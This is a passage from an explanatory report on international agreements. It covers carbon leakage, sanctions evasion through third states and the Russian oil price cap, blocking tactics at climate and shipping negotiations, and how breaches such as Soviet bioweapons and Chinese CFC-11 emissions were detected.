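The leakage rate depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. Suppose a coalition's cut lowers the world price of a fuel by 1 per cent. Outsiders then buy a per cent more, where a is their elasticity of demand. If they account for a share t of world consumption, their extra purchases equal at per cent of it. Producers meanwhile supply s per cent less, where s is the elasticity of supply, so world consumption falls by s per cent. The coalition's own cut must have covered both amounts, s + at. The share that leaked is therefore

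at/(s + at).

If a is 0.5, t is 0.6 and s is 0.7, and the coalition cuts its consumption by 1 per cent of the world total, outsiders increase theirs by 0.3 per cent of that total. World consumption therefore falls by 0.7 per cent, and leakage is 30 per cent.

Now suppose that a coalition of producers leaves fuel in the ground and the price rises by 1 per cent. Buyers everywhere consume *a* per cent less. Producers outside the coalition, who hold a share *u* of world supply, add *su* per cent to the world total. Leakage is *su*/(*a* + *su*). With the same elasticities and outsiders holding 60 per cent of supply, this is 0.42/0.92, or about 46 per cent. Leakage is higher than before because sellers in this example respond more strongly to the price than buyers do.

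| Outsiders' share of the market | Leakage when buyers cut | Leakage when sellers withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 56% |
| 60% | 30% | 46% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% |

A larger coalition loses less, but the elasticities matter just as much. Oil companies keep pumping from wells they have already drilled, so supply may hardly respond to the price at first. If s is 0.1 instead of 0.7, leakage rises from 30 to 75 per cent. If producers sold the same amount at any price, outsiders would burn everything the coalition saved. A coalition could avoid this kind of leakage by cutting its consumption and production by the same amount, which would leave the price unchanged. To do so, its members would need enough fuel of their own to leave in the ground.

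An embargo on sales to one country leaks in the same way as the producers' cut. The price rises in the target's market and outsiders send more. They can do this without growing or pumping more, by diverting cargoes from other customers, who then buy from the countries imposing the embargo. Argentina diverted grain to the Soviet Union in this way in 1980. Because outsiders can divert cargoes, supply to the target can respond to price far more strongly than world production does. If s is 7, leakage is 89 per cent.

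A ban on buying from one country has the same weakness. Other buyers take the target's oil, and the coalition buys from those buyers' former suppliers.

### Estimates of carbon leakage

Branger and Quirion (2014) compared 25 studies, most of which modelled the whole world economy, and found that leakage rates typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14 per cent. Studies of single industries can give higher figures. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* estimates 25 to 30 per cent or much more for steel in the EU's carbon market, unless the regulated firms become substantially cleaner. Steel is easy to ship, whereas the heating and local transport included in an economy-wide average can't move abroad.

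The models also differ in their assumptions about how industries and fuel owners behave. Babiker (2005) found that leakage could exceed 100 per cent if energy-intensive industries can relocate and become more efficient as they grow. In that case, the coalition's cuts would raise world emissions. Models that cover only one period may miss delayed leakage, because a fuel owner who sells less this decade can sell the rest later. But climate policy can also make clean technology cheaper for everyone, which reduces emissions abroad and could even make leakage negative.

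Researchers who look for leakage in trade data have found less of it. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had shifted manufacturing emissions abroad. But Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that the Kyoto Protocol led countries with emission targets to import about 8 per cent more carbon, in the form of goods made with fossil fuels, from countries without targets.

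The low measured rates are only partly reassuring. The EU's carbon price was low for most of the period that Naegele and Zaklan studied, and the EU gave free permits to industries that might leave. Studies that compare regulated industries with unregulated ones also can't detect leakage through the world fuel price, because a lower price affects both. Charges on the carbon in imports would do little to reduce that kind of leakage.

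At the leakage rates in most models, leakage makes emission cuts more expensive, but the cuts still reduce world emissions. With 30 per cent leakage, a coalition that spends $100 to cut a tonne at home spends about $143 for each tonne of net reduction in world emissions.

### Trade through third states

Diverted trade is easiest to trace when a good comes from only one place. Almost all of Ukraine's anthracite, a hard coal, came from Donbas, the eastern region where pro-Russian separatists seized power in 2014. In March 2017 Ukraine banned trade with the region, although its power plants needed the coal. In *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions*, Fisman, Marcolongo and Wu (2025) compared the monthly coal trade figures that countries reported to the United Nations for 2010 to early 2022.

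After the ban, Russia's reported imports of Ukrainian anthracite tripled, while Ukraine reported no exports to Russia. The researchers infer that the coal came from the mines Ukraine had blockaded. Ukraine's imports of anthracite from Russia also rose sharply from almost nothing, so it was probably buying some of its own blockaded coal through a middleman.

The blockade still hurt the mines. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that the mines sold to Russia well below the world price because they had no other customer. Russia charged Ukraine roughly the world price because Ukraine could buy elsewhere. Russian traders seem to have kept the difference.

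Russia itself became the target in 2022, when Western countries banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of its imports by value. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs records to compare sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. Imports of a sanctioned product from a country that had banned its sale fell by 55 per cent. Imports of sanctioned products from all countries together fell by 27 per cent through 2023, so other suppliers and routes did not make up the whole loss. The first figure would cover German machine tools, for example, and the second machine tools from any country, including China, so the difference between them is not a leakage rate.

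Some of the new trade may be sanctions evasion. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) cite an estimate that seven current or former members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, increased their exports to Russia by more than 400 per cent in 2022. But they point out that sanctions would divert trade even if nobody evaded them. A German company that can no longer sell to Russia looks for customers in Kazakhstan, and a Kazakh company faces less competition in Russia. They measure evasion directly by looking at re-exports, goods that a third state imports and then sells on.

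Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that the increase in Western exports of sanctioned goods to three countries in the Caucasus and Central Asia was a small fraction of the fall in direct exports to Russia, but that it was large for some product groups. Even a small total can matter if it consists of parts that a weapons factory can't get elsewhere.

### The price cap on Russian oil

A complete ban on Russian oil would have sent the oil to other countries if they refused to join, or made the price soar if they did join, because the world would have lost one of its largest suppliers. The EU stopped importing Russian crude by sea in December 2022, but it and its allies let other countries buy the oil under a price cap. Western companies, which insured most of the world's tankers, could ship or insure the oil only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel.

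The cap did not require third states to join the sanctions. India could keep buying and use the cap to bargain for a lower price, so its self-interest would help reduce Russia's income. India had bought very little Russian oil before the war, when Europe was the main customer. By October 2026 China was spending €10.7 billion a month on Russian fossil fuels and India €6.4 billion, the most for either country since at least January 2022, according to Wickenden's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026).

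Russia escaped much of the cap by assembling a "shadow fleet" of tankers with no Western owners or insurers. In October 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60 per cent of its seaborne oil, while tankers owned or insured by companies in the G7 and allied countries carried 37 per cent.

The EU lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and decided to reset it every six months at 15 per cent below the average market price. The United States kept its cap at $60, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026). Rudnik and Wiśniewska's *The EU’s twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (2026) reports that the governments froze the EU's cap at $44.10 for a year in July 2026. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) says the freeze is meant to stop Russia benefiting from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

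For much of 2026 the cap can't have had much direct effect on the price of Russian oil. Early in the year Urals, Russia's main export blend, sold for about $40 a barrel, already below the cap, according to KSE Institute figures. In October it sold for $91 to $92, about twice the cap. Western-linked tankers were still carrying more than a third of the oil, which is hard to reconcile with strict enforcement, although refined products have separate caps.

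Unnamed EU officials estimated that freezing the cap would deny Russia €3.5 billion over 12 months, according to Primorske novice's *Ocene EU* (2026). At October's rate, Russia earns that much from fossil fuels in less than five days. Wickenden calculates that a fully enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25 per cent that month. We would expect about the same cut if the cap applied only to the oil on Western-linked tankers, since cutting the price of 37 per cent of the oil by two-thirds removes about a quarter of the revenue.

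### What the discounts cost Russia

Russia has had to sell its oil more cheaply than other exporters, but the discount depends on where it is measured. In early November 2026 Urals was $31 to $33 below Brent, the international benchmark, at Russia's western ports. Russian crude for delivery to India was only $2.25 below Brent, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026).

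Transport explains much of the gap. Voloshin (2026), in *Holding its ground*, estimated in September that shipping a barrel of Urals to China through the Suez Canal cost about $20, and shipping it to India cost $2 less. Before the war, most of this oil made a much shorter journey to Europe. The extra freight is a cost of the sanctions, but Russia doesn't lose all of it, because Russian companies own some of the ships. Russian-flagged tankers carried 47 per cent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in October. Russia's loss is therefore smaller than the discount at the port but larger than the discount on arrival.

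This may explain why estimates based on import prices are so small. The Gaidar Institute, a Russian research body, estimated from Chinese customs data that discounts to Chinese refiners totaled $2.2 billion in 2025, up from $1.45 billion in 2024, The Moscow Times reported in March 2026. Russia earned $160 billion from oil in 2025.

That $160 billion was 16 per cent less than in 2024, but world oil prices had also fallen, so the sanctions did not cause the whole decline. In February 2026 Russia's oil revenue fell to $9.5 billion, its lowest monthly level since the invasion, according to *Export volumes and revenues collapse in February* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026). The war with Iran then raised prices, and by October Russia was earning €754 million a day from all fossil fuels, the most since December 2022. In November the price of Urals fell by about 30 per cent to $64, mainly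 because Brent had fallen, according to *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (Charter'97, 2026).

Because prices are so volatile, any estimate of lost revenue depends on assumptions about what Russia would have earned without the sanctions. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, cite an estimate that the war and sanctions together had cost Russia close to $128 billion in export earnings. In a simpler comparison, Russia earned €193 billion from fossil fuels in the year to February 2026, 27 per cent less than in a comparable period before the invasion. But part of that fall came from gas that Russia itself stopped sending to Europe.

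Members of the coalition have also undermined their own sanctions. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) estimates that EU countries have paid Russia about €220 billion for fossil fuels since the invasion, around a fifth of its energy earnings. Sanctioning countries also buy fuel from refineries abroad that process Russian crude, much as Ukraine bought back its own coal. In October 2026 they bought €1.6 billion of oil products from such refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei.

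### Do third states make sanctions fail?

A sanctioned country can lose a lot of money without changing its policy. Early's *Busted Sanctions* reports that sanctions achieve their aims only 23 to 34 per cent of the time. His study of 96 cases of American sanctions found that they are less likely to succeed when a major trading partner of the target doesn't take part. Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014) reports that one such partner can make sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed in a given year, and makes the United States 7 per cent more likely to give up on them.

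If sanctions had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each year, reducing that chance by 30 per cent would lower it to 3.5 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of success would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. That is a substantial loss, but most of the sanctions that failed would have failed anyway.

In Early's results, foreign aid has a smaller effect on whether sanctions succeed. An increase of about $230 million in a target's annual aid makes sanctions 9 per cent less likely to succeed that year, and a similar fall makes them 9 per cent more likely to succeed. But the increase also makes the United States 41 per cent more likely to give up on the sanctions.

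Findings about outside help depend on how researchers record it. *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In* summarises a 2011 article by Early and Robert Spice, which also covered 96 American cases. They found that support from politically motivated states, known as black knights, did not make sanctions fail on its own but had a strong effect when commercial traders also helped. Early later found, in a book, separate effects for trade and aid. The finding about trade is therefore firmer than the one about political support.

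Which countries join matters, and having many members may add little. McLean and Whang (2010) found in *Friends or Foes?* that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the target's major trading partners support them. Broad cooperation may matter less if the country imposing the sanctions is the target's main trading partner.

All these results are hard to interpret because the target's importance affects both outside support and the outcome. A large country with valuable exports attracts more traders and can hold out longer by itself. Russia would have been hard to coerce even if India had bought none of its oil. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole difference in outcome between Russia and a small, poor target to third states. Controlling for the size of the economy helps, but researchers can't easily measure how much a government cares about the issue in dispute.

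The data may also be biased in the other direction. A government that expects other states to fill the gap may never impose sanctions, so the cases in which third states would have done the most damage may be missing.

A better test would be a case in which outside support ended for reasons unrelated to the target. Cuba comes close, because it lost Soviet aid when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its economy shrank by about a third, but its government did not give in to American demands. One case can't overturn Early's averages, but it shows that losing outside support is not always enough to make a target give in.

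### Sanctions that leak can still hurt

Defenders of sanctions reply that finding other partners still costs the target money, and the evidence supports them on this point. The Donbas mines had to sell cheaply, Russia pays for longer voyages, and its imports of sanctioned goods fell even after rerouting. Early agrees that targets pay a premium when they trade through third states.

However, the countries imposing sanctions lose too. *International Economic Sanctions and Third-Country Effects* presents a model in which a third country that stays out reduces the target's losses, increases those of the country imposing the sanctions, and gains from doing so. In the 1980 grain embargo, the US government spent more to protect its own farmers and traders than the CIA expected the embargo to cost the Soviet Union.

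Whether the remaining cost to the target is useful depends on the aim of the sanctions. A government that regards a war as vital may accept losing 10 or 20 per cent of its export earnings without changing course, so sanctions meant to force a change of policy can achieve nothing even if they leak only moderately. Sanctions meant to weaken an army can partly succeed, because each billion dollars that Russia doesn't earn is a billion it can't spend on the war, even if it never concedes anything. Similarly, if 30 tonnes of a 100-tonne emission cut leak, the remaining 70-tonne cut still reduces warming.

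## How can a few governments block an agreement that most want?

A government that takes part in negotiations may be able to block an agreement entirely, while countries outside an agreement can cancel part of its effect. The number of governments needed to block an agreement depends on the decision rule. At the annual UN climate summits, known as COPs, nearly 200 countries decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can settle a dispute by voting. Both failed to agree on climate measures in late 2026, within two weeks of each other.

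### How many objections it takes

Consensus means that no country formally objects. The 197 states in the UN climate convention use it by default. In the 1990s they could not agree on a voting rule, partly because oil exporters opposed one. Adopting one now would take consensus. The table shows how many states it would take to block a decision under different rules if all 197 voted.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
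|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | 1 |
| Three-quarters majority | 148 | 50 |
| Two-thirds majority | 132 | 66 |
| Simple majority | 99 | 99 |

In practice, the chair has some discretion over which objections count. At the 2010 summit in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared a consensus although Bolivia objected. Overruling Saudi Arabia or the European Union in this way would be much riskier, because later decisions depend on their cooperation or money.

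A country with a veto rarely has to use it in public. Drafters know what that country will refuse and tend to leave it out. The official record then contains a weak agreement and no objection.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has 176 members with one vote each. New rules under its pollution treaty need support from two-thirds of the treaty's parties that vote, not counting abstentions. Opponents can still block the rules after adoption if, by a deadline, objections come from a third of the parties or from parties with half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

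### Why an obstructing state stays in the room

Unlike a free rider, which can save money by leaving an agreement while the others carry on, an obstructing state loses because the others carry on, and leaving won't stop them. Suppose a strong agreement would cost an oil exporter 100 and a weak one would cost it 20. If the exporter walks out and the others adopt the strong agreement, it loses 100 even though it signed nothing. If it stays, it can use its veto and lose nothing, or consent only to the weak version and lose 20.

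In April 2025, US diplomats walked out of International Maritime Organization talks on a charge for shipping emissions and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed it. According to *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026), sixty-three delegations endorsed the plan anyway, and the Americans returned for the next meeting. There, they and their allies got the decision postponed.

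Leaving the IMO would not have helped the United States either. Countries that apply the pollution treaty cannot treat ships from countries outside it more favourably than their own, so American ships would have faced the same rules in most foreign ports.

One reliable objector can block a decision that needs consensus, and Saudi Arabia was going to object in the UN climate talks whether or not the United States attended. The American exit from the UN climate convention, due to take effect in February 2027, is therefore compatible with the reasoning above. At the IMO, opponents of the shipping charge could be outvoted, so they needed every vote they could get.

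### The charge on shipping

Ships produce nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The plan that the 63 delegations endorsed, the Net-Zero Framework, covers the large ships responsible for 85 per cent of the industry's share. It sets two standards for how much greenhouse gas a ship may emit per unit of energy, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as burning it. Both standards tighten every year. A ship that misses only the stricter standard pays a fee on its excess emissions, and one that also misses the looser standard pays a higher fee on the emissions above that standard. The fees go into a fund that rewards the cleanest ships and helps poorer countries with their costs.

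The draft rules set the two fees at $100 and $380 a tonne. In 2028, the first year, the looser standard would be 4 per cent below the 2008 level and the stricter one 17 per cent below it. A ship that still runs at the 2008 level and emits 10,000 tonnes would owe $380 on each of the first 400 tonnes and $100 on each of the next 1,300. The total would be $282,000, or about $28 for each tonne emitted, and it would grow as the standards tightened.

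Zaritsky and Patrick cite figures that put the American share of this at only about $15 per person per year by 2030. They think the US government objects mainly because its own treasury would neither collect nor spend the tax. American officials also want the rules to favour liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter. Saudi Arabia has a more direct reason to oppose the framework, since nearly all ships burn oil products.

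The vote in April 2025 was 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, so well over two-thirds of the votes cast were in favor. Governments still had to adopt the framework formally that October. On the April figures, it would have fallen short of the two-thirds needed if 11 supporters or 16 of the abstaining countries had voted against it instead.

A week before the October decision, three members of Donald Trump's cabinet listed penalties they were considering for countries that backed the framework. These included extra port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on individual officials. Delegates told journalists that American officials had also threatened some of them personally.

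The opponents stalled the framework without having to vote it down. Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year, which took only a simple majority, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, broke with the rest of the EU and abstained. A motion to postpone lets nervous supporters give way without voting against a measure they have endorsed.

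### How a small threat can change a vote

A threat can change a government's vote even if the penalty is far smaller than what the government would gain from the agreement. Suppose a government would gain 100 if the agreement passed and thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that its own vote will decide the result. Voting in favour is then worth only 2 on average, so a penalty of 3 is enough to change its vote, provided it believes the penalty will follow. If every supporter reasons this way, the agreement fails, and each has given up a gain of 100 to avoid a penalty of 3.

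Supporters face the free-rider problem again, because they all share the benefit of passing the measure but each bears the whole penalty for its own vote. Countries with large shipping registries or many seafarers are most vulnerable to port fees and visa restrictions. Supporters could protect themselves by agreeing to vote together and share any losses from retaliation. A secret ballot would also help, because the US government couldn't tell which countries to punish, but it would also prevent citizens from knowing how their own government voted.

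The postponement would have failed if five of its 57 supporters had opposed it, and threats could easily have swayed that many governments. But threats can't explain every vote. China is hard to intimidate with visa restrictions, and many Greek shipowners disliked the framework for their own reasons. Some governments also doubted the scheme itself. Zaritsky and Patrick mention estimates that the fees might not even cover the rewards for clean fuel, let alone help for poorer countries.

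### The second delay

The EU, China, Brazil, small island states and most other parties still backed the framework when the IMO's environment committee met again in the week ending 4 December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026). But the countries against it, most of them oil producers, objected so strongly that it soon became clear the framework would not pass. Delegates cancelled Friday's planned adoption session and postponed the decision until 2027, ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports.

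They also approved a weaker text as a basis for further talks. It would replace the two standards with a single one that splits into two at an unspecified later date, and it leaves the new targets undecided. It would also let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because companies could earn a return on these investments, they might profit from missing their targets. The countries resisting the framework wrote part of its possible replacement, which they could not have done from outside the talks.

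The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the meeting had brought the industry closer to regulation. A weak charge that covers the world's fleet could cut emissions more than a strict one that never takes effect. But Carbon Brief notes that even the weaker text may not win a majority, and Tonga has already objected to parts of it. Ships would now not have to comply until at least 2030.

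Delay helps an obstructing state even if it eventually loses. Large ships last about 25 years, so owners who order oil-burning ships while the rules are uncertain will want fuel for them into the 2050s. Those owners will also have more to lose from a strict rule later.

### The collapse of the Antalya pact

Turkey held the presidency of COP31, the 2026 climate summit in Antalya, while Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. The two governments wanted a "cover decision", a broad political statement accompanying the summit's detailed decisions. They called it the Antalya pact.

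At the 2023 Dubai summit, countries agreed to contribute to "transitioning away" from fossil fuels. In Antalya, Saudi Arabia insisted that the pact must not mention fossil fuels and must promote carbon capture, which traps emissions from burning them. CNA's *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) reports that economic pressure from the war in the Middle East had made the kingdom more reliant on oil. The EU was equally firm. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, promised "a good deal" or "no deal". MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026) reports that the EU and its allies told the presidency in a letter, backed by about 130 countries, that any deal had to mention the transition.

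The final draft appeared early on Sunday 22 November, more than a day after the talks were due to end. It recalled the Dubai decision "in its entirety" and set a goal of capturing carbon on the scale of a billion tonnes by 2035, but it did not name fossil fuels. At least 32 countries, including the EU's members, the UK, Panama and the Marshall Islands, rejected it that afternoon, and the pact failed.

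Countries therefore used the veto at two stages. Saudi Arabia and its allies kept certain words out of the draft, and then the EU, the UK and vulnerable countries rejected the draft because it lacked those words. Judging by their conduct, each side preferred no pact to the other side's version. There was no pact because it required consensus and no wording could satisfy both sides.

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) attributes the failure to the text, which lacked clear references to cutting fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, the money rich countries provide to poorer ones. Several negotiators blamed Saudi Arabia, telling Reuters that Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while other delegations struggled to get meetings. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, said "some oil states" had hijacked the summit. The Turkish presidency denied favouring anyone.

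The Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries, blames the EU for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition. Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance, and thought it already favoured the EU's priorities. Haitham Al Ghais, the head of the oil producers' group OPEC, made a similar case in BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026), though he has an obvious interest in making it.

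The two sides also disagree about who was in the majority. In response to the claim of 130 supporters, Chatterjee and Kung say that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not back the EU's demand. The two totals add up to more than the number of countries in the talks, so some countries must be counted in both. This is possible because a negotiating group's position doesn't bind every member, and small island states spoke on both sides. Both accounts of the last night also rely heavily on unnamed negotiators.

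OPEC is right that the EU and its allies took the final step that stopped the pact. But Saudi Arabia was asking countries to stop naming something they had all agreed to name three years earlier. According to O'Brien's account in the blog post *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026), by the end the EU was asking only for an acknowledgement that some countries were already moving away from fossil fuels. If he is right, Saudi Arabia and the presidency bear more of the blame for the lack of a compromise on fossil fuels.

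The blame is more evenly shared on finance. Hoekstra said before the summit that hopes for progress on it were "dead in the water". Meena Raman of the Third World Network asks in Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026) how developing countries could give up fossil fuels without money. The Marshall Islands, which rejected the pact alongside the EU, also complained that its partners had come "with empty hands".

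Headlines overstated the practical damage. Countries still adopted other decisions, including ones on helping workers through the energy transition and on support after climate disasters, and the Dubai decision still stands. Rejecting the pact prevented a step backwards, but countries can't use a veto to force progress. A country content with existing policy can therefore accept a failed summit much more easily than one losing land to the sea.

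### Voting instead of consensus

Before the pact collapsed, Panama demanded that the summits adopt decisions by simple majority when consensus fails. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that Papua New Guinea and Mexico have long proposed writing voting into the convention, but that countries set the proposal aside again on the first day of COP31.

As a last resort, three-quarters of the countries voting can amend the convention to change the voting rule without consensus. If all 197 voted, that would take 148 votes, more than the roughly 130 countries that backed the letter in Antalya. Even a two-thirds majority would take 132. An amendment also binds only the countries that ratify it, so an oil exporter could refuse to accept the new voting rule.

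Rich countries have their own reason to hesitate about majority voting. Developing countries are most of the convention's members and could use a simple majority to demand far more climate finance than rich countries are willing to pay.

Voting also works less well for climate policy as a whole than for shipping. A majority at the IMO can charge ships from countries that voted against the charge, because those ships need to enter foreign ports. A majority at a climate summit could adopt a stronger text, but it couldn't make Saudi Arabia leave its oil in the ground. The outvoted countries would probably ignore the text, leaving their production and emissions outside the agreement in practice. The IMO's experience also shows that voting doesn't end obstruction. Opponents need more votes to block a measure than they would under consensus, but they can try to win them by threatening vulnerable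 governments.

### Going ahead without the objectors

Willing countries can avoid a veto by making their own agreement. The Antalya pact included a global electrification goal, which failed when the pact did. But around 80 countries signed a separate pledge to meet 35 per cent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief. The pledge survived because it didn't need anyone else's consent, though it doesn't commit the more than 100 countries that didn't sign it.

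Plans, or "roadmaps", for moving away from fossil fuels have a similar history. E3G's *COP30* reports that more than 80 countries at the 2025 summit in Belém, Brazil, wanted the final decision to include such a roadmap. Saudi Arabia, Russia and others refused, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm. Brazil's government then took up the work outside the formal talks, and Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a separate summit on the subject in April 2026. By COP31 the coalitions behind the roadmaps had grown.

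These coalitions can move faster and adopt clearer aims than the full summit, but they leave out the countries whose production matters most. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia produced about 40 per cent of the world's oil in 2023. If every other producer joined a coalition to leave oil in the ground, which is far more than any roadmap has achieved, those three countries would replace about 36 per cent of what the coalition withheld. This estimate uses the earlier fuel-market elasticities of 0.5 for demand and 0.7 for supply. The roadmaps are also voluntary, so even their supporters may not follow them.

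Shipping gives a coalition more power over outsiders. In 2024 the EU began phasing in a charge on emissions from large ships of any nationality. From 2026 it covers all emissions on voyages between EU ports, and half of those on voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere. But a ship that sails from Shanghai to Los Angeles pays the EU nothing, and some companies can reduce their bill by stopping at a port just outside the EU.

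## How do states break or leave agreements, and how are they found out?

A government that no longer wants to keep an agreement can leave it openly or stay in and cheat. In Barrett's ten-country example, a country gains more by cheating than by leaving until the other members notice. Their options depend on the response window, which is the time they have to detect a secret breach and respond before the cheater benefits from it. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme from the other members of a treaty for more than a decade. Factories in China made a banned gas for about five years before scientists reported it.

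### A ban without inspections

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty that would ban such weapons, ban research on them, and allow on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed the research ban and the inspections from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

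At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as civilian. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tonnes of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States.

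The first strong clue came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which can cause anthrax. American intelligence analysts blamed weapons research, but some allies and independent experts thought their evidence was weak, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

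Much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. Internal documents published by the journalist Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show how Moscow reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister objected that sharing information would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the foreign ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May. In August the Soviet foreign minister still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

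The programme continued after its discovery. Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. They kept their protests quiet, probably because they also needed Soviet agreement on German unification and nuclear arms cuts. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. American and European aid converted the Biopreparat sites to civilian work and gave outsiders access to them. But the three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, and nobody outside Russia could say whether the weapons work had ended.

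### A gas that anyone can measure

The Montreal Protocol relies on its members to report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce. According to those reports, the world had stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the start of 2010. One of them, CFC-11, is used to make foam insulation. Scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster after the ban, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly, according to a factsheet from NOAA (2021), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere.

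A rough calculation shows how the slow decline in CFC-11 revealed the breach. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year, so without emissions the concentration would fall at that rate. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4 per cent a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 1.6 per cent. The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes, so emissions were about 80,000 tonnes a year. Researchers using measurements from 13 remote stations and a full model of the atmosphere estimated 70,000. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not explain an increase in emissions.

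Two stations in eastern Asia helped locate the source. They recorded higher concentrations whenever polluted air arrived from eastern China, and researchers used wind records to trace the pollution, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The table gives their estimates in thousands of tonnes a year. The world figure in the second row also covers 2018.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
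| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Scientists announced the unexpected emissions in May 2018. Undercover investigators then found 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces using CFC-11, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*. China's government announced nationwide inspections in August, Reuters (2018) reported. The government soon identified two illegal producers, in Henan and Liaoning, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty*. The air samples had pointed to other provinces.

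Chinese inspectors had missed nearly all of this CFC-11 before then. Official figures in China Daily show that they seized 84 tonnes from 2010 to mid-2018, about 1 per cent of the extra amount that eastern China was emitting in a single year.

Emissions fell quickly once the government acted. By 2019, eastern China was emitting about 10,000 tonnes a year less, roughly 60 per cent of the worldwide fall. Nobody has identified where the rest of the fall occurred, because the monitoring network has too many gaps. The harm to the ozone layer should be limited, although foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it.

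CFC-11 escapes from the factory and has no natural source, so another country can detect it without asking permission. A laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons releases nothing unless something goes wrong, and much of its equipment could also be used to make vaccines. The Chinese companies were breaking Chinese law, so the government could stop them without confessing to anything, whereas Soviet leaders would have had to admit that they had ordered the weapons programme and lied about it.

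Even air sampling works only where someone pays for it. NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* quotes a 2020 finding that stations are largely absent from South America, most of Africa and several parts of Asia. IISD reports that delegates at a July 2025 meeting heard that planned cuts at NOAA and NASA threatened the existing network, and that several objected to relying on "just one country". In 2026 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which serves the Montreal Protocol, was assessing sites for new stations in five priority regions, but these sites did not yet include possible locations in Russia, Nigeria or Mexico.

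### Inspections that show too much

When a breach leaves no trace outside a country's borders, inspectors could look for it inside, but governments often refuse to admit them. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that even a government that doesn't intend to cheat may have good reason to refuse. An inspector who comes to check that a base has no banned missiles also learns how well defended the base is.

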